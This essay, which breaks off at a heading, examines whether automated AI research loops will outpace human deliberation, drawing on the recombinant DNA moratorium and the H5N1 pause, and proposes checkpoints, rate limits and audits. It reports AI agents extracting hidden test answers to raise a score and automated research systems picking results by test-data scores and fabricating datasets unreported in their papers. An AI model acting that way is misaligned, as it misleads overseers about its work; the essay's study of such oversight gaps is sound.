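# Tempo mismatch between automated research cycles and human deliberation

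## What a research pause is and why speed might rule it out

A research pause is a deliberate stop in a line of scientific work while people decide whether it should continue, and on what terms. Scientists have seldom used one. The best-known pause began in July 1974, when a committee led by the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to put off some experiments with recombinant DNA (DNA that combines genes from different species) until an international conference could assess the hazards. The conference met about seven months later, in February 1975, at Asilomar, California. Researchers everywhere kept to the request in the meantime, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

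AI systems can finish an experiment before people could schedule a meeting to discuss it. In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who helped found OpenAI, described leaving an AI coding agent alone for two days to look for faster ways of training a small language model. Kahn reported in *‘The Karpathy Loop’* (2026) that the agent ran 700 experiments, which is about one every four minutes.

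Karpathy's experiments gave no one a reason to stop and discuss them, because the agent was adjusting 630 lines of code for a very small model and a bad idea wasted a few minutes of computing. They are relevant here for their tempo. If the same way of working spreads to hazardous research, a step that people wanted to stop and think about may happen before they have the chance. Whether it does depends on several quantities that are easy to confuse, so it helps to define the terms first.

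### Terms

Karpathy's system is an *automated research loop*, in which AI proposes an experiment, runs it, reads the result and chooses the next one with little or no human action. In one pass, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it, the agent changes the training script, runs it for a fixed few minutes, and reads a single number that measures the model's error. It keeps the change if the error fell, undoes it if the error rose, and starts again. *Cycle time* is the time from proposing one experiment to choosing the next, which is minutes in Karpathy's system.

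A *deliberative pause* is an intentional stop in a line of research while people decide whether and how it should continue. A single laboratory can pause on its own. Berg held off on part of his own work before he asked anyone else to, because he could not be certain that he and his staff were safe. A *moratorium* is a deliberative pause that a whole field or several organisations observe together. It need not cover everything the field does. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* recounts that the 1974 moratorium applied to two types of experiment, and for a third type the organisers only advised care.

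When research is paused rather than given up, someone still has to decide whether to resume it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a 2026 essay on how the AI company is automating its own research, lists what people would have to settle before a credible pause in advanced AI development: what triggers it, what ends it, and who judges whether either condition has been met.

That decision takes *deliberation time*, the time people need to understand a question, hear objections and reach a decision. For recombinant DNA, it ran to months. Deliberation time matters because some acts are *irreversible steps*, meaning they cannot be undone. One example is releasing a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, because anyone can then copy and run them. According to Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*, the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 was found after its release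 to be capable of producing child sexual abuse material. Copies still circulated widely after it was withdrawn. Publishing a method is also irreversible. In December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic withheld details of how they had found weaknesses in current cryptography, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic speed up efforts to prevent cryptography attacks*.

*Lead time* (*L*) is the time between the first visible warning and the irreversible step. The *window for hesitation* (*W*) is the part of the lead time in which people know they have a choice and can still stop. It is usually shorter than the lead time, and it is meaningful if it is at least as long as the deliberation time (*W* ≥ *D*). Suppose a test result on 1 March hints that a method is dangerous, somebody reads the result on 11 March, and the method goes online on 31 March. The lead time is 30 days and the window is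 20. If the people in charge need two weeks to decide, the window is meaningful. If they need 25 days, it isn't, though it would have been if somebody had read the result by 6 March.

Three devices might give people more time to deliberate when automated research moves fast. The first, a *checkpoint*, is a point in a research process that work may not pass until a person approves it. *Auto-RecSys* (2026) describes an automated research system for recommendation algorithms with two checkpoints, one where a researcher selects the idea and one where the researcher reviews the implementation. The system's fully autonomous mode skips both. The second, a *rate limit*, is a cap on how much research may run, or how many results may come out, in a given period. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites one such proposal, to cap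 the computing power used for research on making AI more capable.

An *escalation threshold* is a measured level, fixed in advance, that triggers a stop or a decision by someone more senior. Bodkin and colleagues include something close to one in their scheme. Independent auditors question researchers about work they had directed AI to do, and the researchers may not use AI to answer. A failed audit halts that piece of work until the researchers fix the failure. After repeated failures, the whole unit loses its authority to release anything.

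The last term, *verification debt*, is the checking that people haven't yet done on results that later work already relies on. It builds up easily in a loop that builds on its own successes. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) documents such a loop, in which every improvement becomes the baseline for the next experiment. If a bug produced the tenth experiment's good score and nobody looks until the hundredth, up to ninety later results may need checking again. Bodkin and colleagues found signs of such a backlog in leading open-source AI projects, where code output had grown while human review comments per line had fallen.

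### Doubt, objection and collective decision

People use the word "hesitation" for at least three different things, and a faster pace of research would not affect them equally.

The quickest kind of pause is private doubt. In 2013 Kevin Esvelt, a young biologist advised by the geneticist George Church, realised that the gene-editing tool CRISPR could spread a genetic change through an entire wild population over generations, which biologists call a gene drive. Pollack and Cobb (2022), in *Are there any good experiments that should not be done?*, write that Esvelt told no one for a month, not even his supervisor. Harvard Magazine's *What is a gene drive?* (2016) does not mention this silence, but it reports that Esvelt and Church began work on safety protocols before doing any experiments. Doubt like Esvelt's requires no meeting or permission, but it does require a person to be present before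 work on the idea begins.

A colleague's objection takes longer, because someone outside the work has to hear of it, understand it and get an answer. Robert Pollack's case is the standard example. In June 1971, while teaching a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, he learned of a plan in Berg's laboratory that might have put DNA from SV40, a virus that causes cancer in hamster cells, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. His objection persuaded Berg to hold off. Objecting can also take courage. Pollack and a colleague, Joseph Sambrook, drafted a letter to *Science* and *Nature* about the dangers of such experiments, and proposed that scientists ask whether an experiment needs doing at all. They never sent it, because they feared that Cold Spring Harbor's director, James Watson, would retaliate.

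Stopping research amounts to a moratorium only when the decision is collective. After two research groups made H5N1 bird flu transmissible through the air in 2011, 40 virologists agreed to pause such work for 60 days while they improved its safety protocols. According to Pollack and Cobb, this was the only time between Asilomar and their own article that scientists decided against doing potentially dangerous experiments. They argue that the participants at Asilomar and in the H5N1 pause worried about how to do the research safely and hardly asked whether it was legitimate. So even a successful pause may leave the question of legitimacy unaddressed, and a pause that took it up would presumably need more time.

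One of these kinds of hesitation can lead to another. Pollack's objection started the debate that ended in a moratorium three years later, in 1974. A private doubt can take only an afternoon, so a faster research process would rule out collective decisions before private doubts, unless it also removed the person who would have had the doubt.

J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, gave the classic reason for raising doubts early. "When you see something that is technically sweet, you go ahead and do it," he testified at his security clearance hearing in April 1954. He added that scientists argue about what to do with it only after they have had their technical success, and that this was how it had gone with the atomic bomb.

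The remark is one man's account of work he took part in, and Esvelt's conduct is a counterexample, so it doesn't establish a general rule about scientists. But it does identify success as the point when stopping becomes harder. Before then, a researcher with doubts only has to leave the work undone, but once the result exists, they have to persuade everyone else who has plans for it.

Some automated loops turn the habit Oppenheimer described into a procedure. The agent in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* compares each result with the best so far, keeps it if it is better, discards it if not, and moves on to the next hypothesis. The procedure has no step for considering whether the line of work should continue. A person outside the loop has to raise that question, and the loop keeps producing results while they do.

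### The argument from speed

The case for thinking that automation will put an end to research pauses has three premises and a conclusion.

1. A deliberative pause is possible only if the time between the warning and the irreversible step is long enough for people to deliberate.
2. The automation of research shortens the time between the warning and the irreversible step.
3. Deliberation does not get shorter along with it.
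4. Therefore, as automation spreads through research, deliberative pauses disappear.

In symbols, premise 1 requires *W* ≥ *D*. Since *W* cannot exceed *L*, a pause is impossible once *L* drops below *D*. Under premise 2, *L* falls, and under premise 3, *D* does not fall with it. The conclusion follows only if *L* falls below *D*, so premise 2 must be about how much *L* falls as well as whether it falls. Cutting a lead time from three years to one would still leave time for a seven-month deliberation. Premise 2 also has to be about lead time and not just cycle time, because a loop with five-minute cycles can run for a year before anyone publishes or releases anything.

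The most similar published argument is about society in general. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) imagine the technical and political history of 1925 to 2025 compressed into ten years. The Cuban missile crisis then lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. They quote his brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations and believed that a decision forced within twenty-four hours would have been quite different and much riskier. They point out that if everything sped up equally, history would simply happen faster, and that problems arise because some parts stay slow. They therefore also reverse the thought experiment, so that technology advances at its historical pace but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

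Their reasons for expecting human decisions to lag bear directly on premise 3. It is hard to speed up how people think, learn and deal with one another, and institutions follow set schedules. They give the example of the American drug regulator, which met to discuss emergency authorisation of the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine almost a month after the trial results were announced, possibly because it has to give at least 15 days' public notice. Anthropic makes the same point about elections, which greater intelligence cannot bring forward when a constitution sets the date.

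Deliberation might even get slower. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) raises the possibility that automated research will produce results that are harder for people to understand, for instance because they use novel mathematics, and that companies will employ fewer researchers who could check them. In that case *D* would rise while *L* fell. But MacAskill and Moorhouse allow that very capable AI advisers might help decision-makers significantly, though human brains and institutional schedules would still determine how fast decisions are made. They conclude that people should prepare early, a milder claim than that pauses will disappear.

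The recombinant DNA pause, discussed next, tests premise 1 by showing how much time a real pause took and whether time was the main thing it needed. Premise 2 depends on how automated loops run in practice and where people still make decisions. At Anthropic, human code review has become a bottleneck. As long as research has to wait for reviewers, some lead time remains, so premise 2 holds only if reviewers step aside or fall behind. Premises 2 and 3 both require measurement, because we can only learn whether windows have become shorter than deliberation times by comparing actual examples of each.

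Checkpoints, rate limits and escalation thresholds are meant to make premise 2 false. A checkpoint makes the loop wait for a person, a rate limit slows the whole stream, and a threshold is supposed to trigger the warning earlier. The 2026 pause in AI cryptography research is relevant to the conclusion because the question of stopping came up after AI had sped up the work. It also complicates premise 1, because time may be necessary for a pause but not sufficient if a rival can take the irreversible step while everyone else deliberates.

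## How the recombinant DNA pause of 1974–1975 worked

The seven-month moratorium on recombinant DNA experiments fell in the middle of a five-year argument that began with one scientist's objection and ended with federal guidelines. Most of those five years went into getting people to agree there might be a problem and, later, writing rules.

| Interval | Length | How people spent it |
|---|---|---|
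| Pollack's objection (June 1971) to the first Asilomar meeting (January 1973) | 19 months | Berg gave up an experiment and organised a meeting on laboratory hazards |
| First Asilomar meeting to the Gordon Conference, a scientific meeting in New Hampshire (June 1973) | 5 months | Two California laboratories got bacteria to copy spliced DNA |
| Gordon Conference to a committee meeting at MIT (17 April 1974) | 10 months | The National Academy of Sciences received a letter of concern and asked Berg for advice |
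| MIT meeting to the Berg letter in *Science* (26 July 1974) | 100 days | The committee wrote its request and gathered signatures |
| Berg letter to the Asilomar conference (24 February 1975) | 7 months | Scientists kept to the moratorium while working groups assessed hazards |
| Asilomar conference to the guidelines (23 June 1976) | 16 months | A government committee wrote detailed rules while most research resumed |

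### From an objection to a moratorium

Pollack learned of the experiment from Janet Mertz, a doctoral student in Berg's laboratory who planned to put SV40 genes into *E. coli*. She had little experience of growing animal cells, so Berg recommended her for Pollack's summer course, where she described her plan during a class discussion of safety. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* recounts that Pollack urged Berg to stop the work at once, and that Mertz told Berg she would not go ahead. Berg took longer to decide because at first he saw no real danger. In October 1971 his colleague David Jackson joined SV40 DNA to a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy separately from their chromosome, making the first molecule to combine DNA from two unrelated species. That winter Berg decided that nobody in his laboratory would put the molecule into living cells.

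The technique kept improving anyway. In 1972 Mertz and a Stanford colleague, Ronald Davis, found that the enzyme EcoRI leaves "sticky" ends when it cuts DNA, and that these ends rejoin easily. By June she had used the enzyme to make SV40 recombinants of her own. She sterilised them instead of putting them into bacteria.

About 100 scientists attended the first Asilomar meeting in January 1973, which was mainly about the hazards of working with viruses. Recombinant DNA came up only incidentally, according to *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research* (Peterson, 2010). Berg said that failing to define the hazards would be playing "Russian roulette" with other people's health as well as their own. Francis Black of Yale answered that precautions would delay cancer research, and that even five or ten deaths might be justified by the lives it would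 save. The participants agreed to find out more before anyone did large-scale recombinant work. Berg also had his own staff tested for exposure to the virus SV40. All of them had antibodies to it, though none had fallen ill.

Two months later Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco joined pieces of two drug-resistance plasmids and got *E. coli* to copy the result. Cohen wanted to keep this quiet until they published, but Boyer announced it at the Gordon Conference in June, and a majority of attendees voted to write to the National Academy of Sciences. The conference chairs, Singer and Söll (1973), asked the Academy to set up a study committee. They did not call for a halt, although the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* dates that call to this meeting.

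The Academy turned to Berg. Meanwhile Cohen had been receiving requests for his plasmids, and Time's *Doomsday* reports that some came from scientists planning the tumour virus experiment that Berg had given up. "I was really shocked," Berg recalled. His committee met at MIT in April 1974 and quickly agreed to ask for a temporary stop. Eleven people, including Cohen and Boyer, signed the published letter.

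### Which experiments stopped

Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists throughout the world to put off two kinds of experiment:

- making new plasmids that might give bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxins that those strains lacked, or that combined resistances to useful antibiotics in ways unknown in nature;
- joining DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses to plasmids, or to any other DNA that copies itself.

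They also asked researchers to think carefully before joining other animal DNA to plasmids, because many types of animal cell contain DNA sequences also found in tumour viruses. They asked for no limits on other recombinant work. They acknowledged that the danger was potential and that hardly any data existed. The pause was to last until researchers had better evaluated the hazards or found ways to prevent the molecules from spreading.

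Nobody could enforce the pause. The committee had the Academy's endorsement but no authority over laboratories. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government agency that funded most of the research, could have withheld money, but it had no rules of its own until 1976. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015) and the National Library of Medicine both say that everyone complied. Since no one was inspecting laboratories, they can only report that no violation is known.

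### The conference and the guidelines

Berg, Baltimore and colleagues counted 155 participants, 21 of them from the press, in *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*. Working groups had met once or twice beforehand to draft proposals. The organisers wrote a provisional statement at the end of the third day, and on the last day the participants argued over each section and voted by show of hands. A large majority approved the final document, but Grace reports that Cohen, the geneticist Joshua Lederberg, and James Watson, who had signed the Berg letter, voted against it.

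The conference ended the moratorium for most experiments, on condition that researchers contained the organisms they made. In the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) wrote that containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible, but admitted that the estimates would be "difficult and intuitive at first". Some experiments stayed off limits, including any that cloned DNA from highly dangerous pathogens or genes for toxins.

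NIH then took sixteen months to turn these principles into rules. *Chronology of Major Events Associated with Formulation of Policy on Recombinant DNA* (1976) shows that most of this time went to drafting and review. An NIH advisory committee met right after Asilomar and recommended the conference's proposals as interim rules. It produced its own draft in July 1975. Many scientists wrote in to criticise the draft, mostly for being too lax, so a subcommittee wrote another version. In December the committee compared three texts line by line and voted on them item by item. A public hearing followed in February 1976.

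NIH's director, Fredrickson, recalled in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that by then the Asilomar agreements were "losing their hold on the scientists". He therefore issued the guidelines before completing the environmental impact statement that federal law called for, which took until October 1977. The unenforced restraint had lasted long enough for a conference, but it was weakening after about a year and a half.

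The guidelines took effect on 23 June 1976 for NIH's own laboratories, grantees and contractors (NIH, 1976). Some sources date them to July, probably because the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal, printed them on 7 July.

The guidelines combined two kinds of barrier. Physical containment ran from P1 to P4. P1 meant standard laboratory practice, P2 added a few precautions such as avoiding aerosols, P3 required a laboratory under negative air pressure, and P4 called for airlocks, protective clothing and showers on the way out. Biological containment ran from EK1 to EK3 and relied on bacteria that would survive poorly outside the laboratory. EK1 was the ordinary K-12 laboratory strain of *E. coli*. For EK2, researchers had to weaken the bacteria or the plasmids so that no more than one bacterium in 100 million would be expected to survive outside. EK3 also required tests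 in animals to confirm this.

Singer (1977), in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines*, lists the combination that each type of experiment required. These are some of the entries for "shotgun" experiments, in which researchers cut up all of an organism's DNA and insert the unsorted pieces into *E. coli*:

| Source of the DNA | Required containment |
|---|---|
| Bacteria in the lowest hazard class that naturally exchange genes with *E. coli* | P1 and EK1 |
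| Plants | P2 and EK1 |
| Birds | P3 and EK2 |
| Primates | P3 and EK3, or P4 and EK2 |

Primate DNA needed the strictest containment because its genes might work in the human body and primate tissue might harbour viruses that infect people. Researchers could lower either the physical (P) or the biological (EK) containment by one level if they purified a DNA fragment to 99% and showed that it carried no harmful genes. For bird DNA, that meant P2 with EK2, or P3 with EK1.

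The weakened EK2 bacteria were meant to be unlikely to survive an accidental escape. Singer estimates that a typical laboratory accident releases a few hundred or a thousand bacteria. If 1,000 EK2 bacteria escaped, the expected number of survivors would be 1,000 × 10⁻⁸, or 0.00001, which is roughly one survivor per 100,000 such accidents. This assumes the bacteria were as weak outside the laboratory as the tests suggested.

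The guidelines still came close to banning some work. Nobody had submitted an EK3 system for certification by January 1977, so primate experiments could go ahead only in the few P4 laboratories that existed. NIH also prohibited several kinds of experiment outright, including releasing recombinant organisms into the environment. The guidelines applied only to research that NIH supported (Congressional Research Service, 1982). Other federal agencies adopted them for their own grantees, but compliance was at first voluntary for private companies.

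### Why the moratorium held

The field was so small in 1974 that the people best placed to break the moratorium could sign a single letter. Michael Imperiale, a biologist at the University of Michigan, spoke of "a very tiny number of people" in Michigan Public's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* (2025), and doubted that anyone could repeat Asilomar now that the tools are cheap and widespread.

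Those people also controlled the materials. Boyer's laboratory was a major source of EcoRI, and Cohen had the plasmid that made the work easy. A researcher who wanted to do a deferred experiment would probably have had to ask one of them for supplies. Suppliers had already begun to think about whom they should supply. In 1972, according to Peterson, a government virologist named Andrew Lewis received requests for a hybrid of SV40 and a human virus. Scientists normally share such samples after publishing, but Lewis wanted to send his only to laboratories that could handle them safely, and his superiors agreed that he should limit distribution.

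Having one main funder mattered less during the moratorium than afterwards. American researchers knew that NIH could stop funding them, which may have encouraged them to comply, but that can't explain why laboratories abroad complied too. It probably helped that Berg's committee asked researchers to give up just two kinds of experiment, until a meeting only months away, and left them free to do other work.

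In 1971, research was slow enough that Pollack could object while the experiment was still a plan, four months before Jackson made the first SV40 recombinant. By 1973, research was moving faster than the discussion. Cohen and Boyer went from a conversation at a conference in Hawaii in November 1972 to a working experiment in March 1973. They and John Morrow, another of Berg's students, got bacteria to copy frog DNA four months after the Gordon Conference. Scientists did not ask for a moratorium until thirteen months after that conference. By then Mertz and Davis had published their splicing method, and Cohen and Boyer had published theirs.

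If the outcome had depended only on speed, the moratorium would have come too late. Mertz had her SV40 recombinants in June 1972, and a year earlier she had shown that she could get a plasmid into *E. coli*, so she could have put the recombinants into the bacteria. For the two years before the Berg letter, she didn't, mainly because she and Berg had decided against it.

They decided against the experiment because Pollack heard of the plan and raised a hazard that Mertz had not seriously considered and Berg had not seen. Peterson quotes the microbiologist Norman Zinder, who said that most early workers in the field came from biochemistry or molecular biology and did not know the usual precautions against infection. Noticing the hazard depended on someone with different training hearing about the experiment, and no formal arrangement ensured that anyone would.

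That informal channel was unreliable. Morrow was Berg's student and Cohen worked down the hallway, yet they did the frog experiment with Boyer without Berg's knowledge. Timing also mattered, since Pollack could ask Berg to drop his experiment only because it was still a plan. Attendees at the Gordon Conference heard of an experiment that was already finished, so they could only write a letter about what might come next.

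So the channel mattered more than slowness, although it needed some slowness to work. If Mertz could have gone from idea to modified bacteria in an afternoon, she would have arrived at Cold Spring Harbor with a result. This also suggests revising the first premise of the argument from speed, which requires enough time to deliberate before the irreversible step. In that time, the scientists of 1974 only had to agree to stop, which gave them seven months to argue about the rest. A pause can create much of the time needed for deliberation if everyone able to take the irreversible step joins in.

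### Criticisms of the pause

Critics have long complained that the scientists discussed only safety. At the opening session of the 1975 conference, the biologist David Baltimore, one of the organisers, ruled out discussion of the genetic engineering of humans and military uses. The organisers considered inviting Ethan Signer, an MIT biologist who wanted to talk about eugenics and who should control research, but did not invite him. Mertz thought that society, not scientists, should decide whether a discovery was for society's benefit.

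Baltimore's reason was that questions of values and politics could obscure the technical discussion of hazards. This has some merit, since the participants had three and a half days and left with recommendations that almost all of them supported. NIH later broadened the discussion by consulting specialists in law, ethics, consumer affairs and the environment, but by then most of the research had resumed, so they were advising on the conditions for work already under way. The debate was narrow even on safety. Fredrickson regretted that the molecular biologists had not brought in experts on infection, who would have known how unlikely the laboratory strain of *E. coli* was to become an epidemic pathogen.

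A second complaint concerns money. Cohen submitted the invention to Stanford's licensing office on 24 June 1974, a month before he and Boyer asked others in print to hold back. Stanford applied for a patent in November, during the moratorium. Morrow and another co-author, Robert Helling, refused to sign away their claims as inventors. Berg knew about the application and worried that publicity would derail the safety discussion.

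Stanford had a filing deadline to meet, and its lawyers said that neither Cohen nor Boyer would profit personally. The university also argued that a patent would make research safer, because Stanford could require companies to follow the NIH guidelines in return for a licence. Filing a patent did not break the moratorium, which covered only experiments. The safety argument looks weak, however, given how some researchers treated the NIH rules during the race to clone the insulin gene. In early 1977 a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco used a plasmid that NIH had not yet certified. His colleagues discovered the breach on 4 February and kept working with the clones into March before destroying them. An observer in Boyer's laboratory wrote that among the young scientists there "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules". The moratorium had stopped some experiments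 for a few months without ending the competition, and the same problem arises in the 2026 pause in AI cryptography research.

The third criticism is that the danger turned out to be slight. Watson soon decided that he had been wrong to sign the letter. NIH relaxed its rules from January 1979, after experiments with *E. coli* had done no harm, and no epidemic has come from recombinant DNA research since. Fredrickson conceded that people might one day see the affair as a "social aberration". He still thought the scientists had been right to pause, because they could not have known the outcome and uncertainty about a risk is a reason for caution.

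His defence works better for the moratorium than for the guidelines that followed. The moratorium delayed two kinds of experiment for seven months, while the guidelines restricted far more research. Fredrickson wrote that the guidelines needed revision within six months of their release but barely changed for two and a half years, partly because NIH had not included a procedure for changing them. The moratorium itself also did little to show that the hazards were small. The participants at Asilomar resumed work because they thought they could contain the organisms, and only years of experience showed that they had been too cautious.

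### The H5N1 pause of 2012

In January 2012, influenza researchers announced a 60-day pause in H5N1 bird flu work that ended up lasting about a year. Like the recombinant DNA researchers, they were a small group who mostly knew one another, and they stopped voluntarily. But they stopped at a later stage, when the virus was already spreading through the air between laboratory ferrets, which researchers use as stand-ins for people. Pollack had objected to an experiment before anyone had done it, whereas the H5N1 pause could only affect further experiments and the conditions for doing them.

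*Nature* published one of the two studies in May 2012 and *Science* published the other in June, while the pause was still on. The scientists had stopped making new viruses, which they could start again whenever they chose, but the pause did not prevent the irreversible step of publishing the methods.

The two groups also planned the end of their pauses differently. Berg's committee tied the moratorium to progress on the hazards and asked for a meeting where scientists could judge that progress. The influenza researchers set a number of days at the start, but their pause lasted about six times that long. In October 2014 the US government suspended funding for some experiments that could make viruses more dangerous. Hank Greely observes in Stanford Law School's *On Asilomars* that the government imposed this suspension from the top down, rather than scientists in the field adopting it themselves.

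## How an automated research loop runs and where people still decide

Mertz went to Pollack's course to learn a skill, and an automated research loop eliminates many trips like this. Some of them only wasted time, but others showed the work to someone else who could object.

### One pass through the loop

This is roughly how researchers went through the loop before AI could do any of it:

| Step | What a researcher did | Where the delay came from | Who could object |
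|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Chose a problem and found money for it | Approval from a supervisor and a funder | The supervisor and the funder's reviewers |
| Hypothesis | Read, talked to colleagues, presented the idea | Reading, and waiting for a seminar slot | Anyone at the seminar |
| Code or protocol | Wrote the program or planned the procedure | Learning new skills, and waiting for favours | The colleague who helped |
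| Run | Got materials, booked equipment, did the experiment | Deliveries, queues and the experiment itself | A supplier, or whoever ran the equipment |
| Analysis | Cleaned the data and showed the group | Slow calculations, and waiting for a group meeting | The rest of the group |
| Next step | Thought it over, often with a supervisor | Nights, weekends and the supervisor's diary | The supervisor, or the researcher on reflection |
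| Write-up | Drafted a paper and sent it to a journal | Drafting and peer review | Co-authors and referees, once the result existed |

Two systems cover all seven steps. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes The AI Scientist, which does machine-learning research entirely on computers. *Closing the empirical loop* (Wehr, Rideaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that runs psychology experiments on human volunteers.

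People still supply the question in both systems. A user of The AI Scientist names a subfield, and Wehr and colleagues gave their system three topics, including visual memory and rotating shapes in the mind.

The AI Scientist then builds an archive of hypotheses, each with a rationale and an experimental plan. It searches the literature and discards ideas that are too close to published work. The psychology system screens its ideas for novelty, feasibility and the potential for a breakthrough. A dangerous idea can pass all of these tests, but someone at a seminar might point out the danger.

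Next, the psychology system writes a protocol as a pre-registration, a plan that researchers fix before they collect data. The AI Scientist writes code. It gets a basic version working, tunes it, runs the main experiments, and then removes parts one at a time to learn which matter. At each stage it tries many variants and carries the best one forward.

During the analysis, The AI Scientist takes notes after each experiment in the style of a laboratory journal. Automated analysis can go wrong in ways that are hard to notice. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested a later version of The AI Scientist and another open-source system on an artificial task. Both systems chose which experiments to report partly by their scores on the test data, which researchers are supposed to keep aside for a final check, and this makes a method look better than it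 is. Both also sometimes made up their own datasets or used only part of the data they had, and left this out of the papers they wrote.

Choosing the next step used to depend on a researcher's judgement, and Anthropic has tried to measure how well its Claude models make that choice. It collected 129 moments from real research sessions in early 2026 at which a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction. Claude models saw only the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of these comparisons, and the best of April 2026 won 64%. The researchers had chosen poorly in all of these cases, which made their choices easier to beat. In 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better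 only about 20% of the time.

Finally, The AI Scientist fills in a conference template section by section, searches for papers to cite over 20 rounds, and passes the manuscript to an automated reviewer. Human referees may not catch many flaws either. When Luo and colleagues had an AI auditor look for flaws in automated research, it classified 51% of cases correctly from the paper alone, and 74% when it also had code and logs of the whole process.

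Delay alone seldom gave anyone else a chance to object. Someone who waited three days for a shared machine had time to doubt the experiment, but nobody else learned anything about it. Waiting for a reviewer was more useful because another person then read the work. In a conference talk on Conffab, a speaker who had worked on automated coding at Google's research laboratory X mentioned small edits that needed a three-day review. Seminars were even more useful because they drew people with different training, as Pollack's course did.

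One Anthropic employee said work there used to run on "a gift economy of small favors", such as helping a colleague get a script running. Each favour created "a little debt, a little mutual awareness". Claude has replaced many of these favours because it is faster and nobody owes it anything. The employee regretted the loss of collaboration and wasn't thinking about hazards. But somebody who helps with a script usually learns what it is for, so with fewer favours, fewer people probably know what their colleagues are doing.

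Automated loops leave much better records than most laboratories. Anthropic's agents, in the project described below, posted their findings to a shared forum, and their logs kept the failed ideas that researchers normally leave out of papers. A person who read all these records would know more about the project than most seminar audiences learn about the work presented to them. But the loop runs just as well if nobody reads them, whereas Mertz had to talk to someone to learn to grow cells.

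### Anthropic's evidence

The most detailed figures on how much faster a loop can run come from Anthropic's essay of June 2026. Anthropic sells the models it was measuring. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, Wharton business school professor Ethan Mollick saw some marketing in the essay alongside "very sincere beliefs". Two of the essay's experiments have designs clear enough to assess.

In the first, Anthropic gives each new model the same code for training a small AI model and asks it to make that code run as fast as possible. The model rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. The result must pass the same correctness checks throughout. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

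Anthropic warns against reading 52 as a speed-up of real training runs, because the number depends on how inefficient the starting code was. The comparison between models is sounder, since they all started from the same code. The figures show that the models became much better at this kind of work, but not how quickly they did the work, because Anthropic gives the hours a person needs and not the hours Claude took.

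The second experiment was an open research problem. AI systems may one day be more capable than the people who supervise them, and researchers study this by having a weak model supervise a strong one. The weak model labels some training data, with mistakes, and the strong model learns from the labels. The question is how much of its potential the strong model reaches in spite of the mistakes. Researchers measure this as the performance gap recovered:

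PGR = (*P* − *P*weak) / (*P*strong − *P*weak)

Here *P* is the strong model's score after learning from the weak model's labels, *P*weak is the weak model's own score, and *P*strong is the strong model's score after learning from correct labels. A PGR of 0 means the strong model did no better than the weak model, and a PGR of 1 means it did as well as it would have with correct labels. Suppose the weak model gets 60% of answers right and the strong model would get 80% after learning from correct labels. Then a PGR of 0.23 corresponds to a score of 64.6%, and a PGR of 0.97 to 79.4%.

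*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, compares human researchers with Claude agents on a task of predicting which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a score of 0.23. Nine Claude agents then worked on the problem for five days, or 800 hours in total across the agents, and reached 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000. The agents proposed ideas, ran experiments, shared results and code, and sent their predictions to a server that returned a score. Each agent worked for about 89 hours and each training run took less than two, so an agent had time for more than 40 runs in a row.

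The comparison isn't quite even, because the people were tuning existing methods while the agents could invent new ones and submit unlimited attempts. The agents mainly produced far more research in about the same time, taking five days where the people had taken seven. Most of their advantage came from working in parallel and around the clock. Wen and colleagues expect that thousands of agents could compress months of research into hours.

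The totals also understate what people contributed. People chose the problem and how to score it, and they gave each of the nine agents a different starting direction. When Wen and colleagues left out the starting directions, the agents soon settled on a few approaches and got worse results.

The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. On a mathematics version of the task, they noticed that the most common answer was often the correct one, and they worked out some of the hidden test answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching whether the score went up. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, so someone had to check how the agents got a score before trusting it.

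The results carried over only partly to other settings. Two methods that the agents found on the chatbot task also worked on mathematics, but only one of them worked on coding. When the researchers tried one of the agents' best ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, it improved the score by half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect they applied the method badly, because they tried only one simple way of getting the model's own judgements. For now, the experiment shows that agents can do this research well on small models when a computer can score the answer.

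Many problems do come with a score of that kind. In a follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents develop training methods against ten kinds of bad behaviour in AI models, such as deception and flattery. The researchers picked these problems because public tests for them already existed. The agents' best methods significantly reduced the behaviours they targeted.

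### Other measured times

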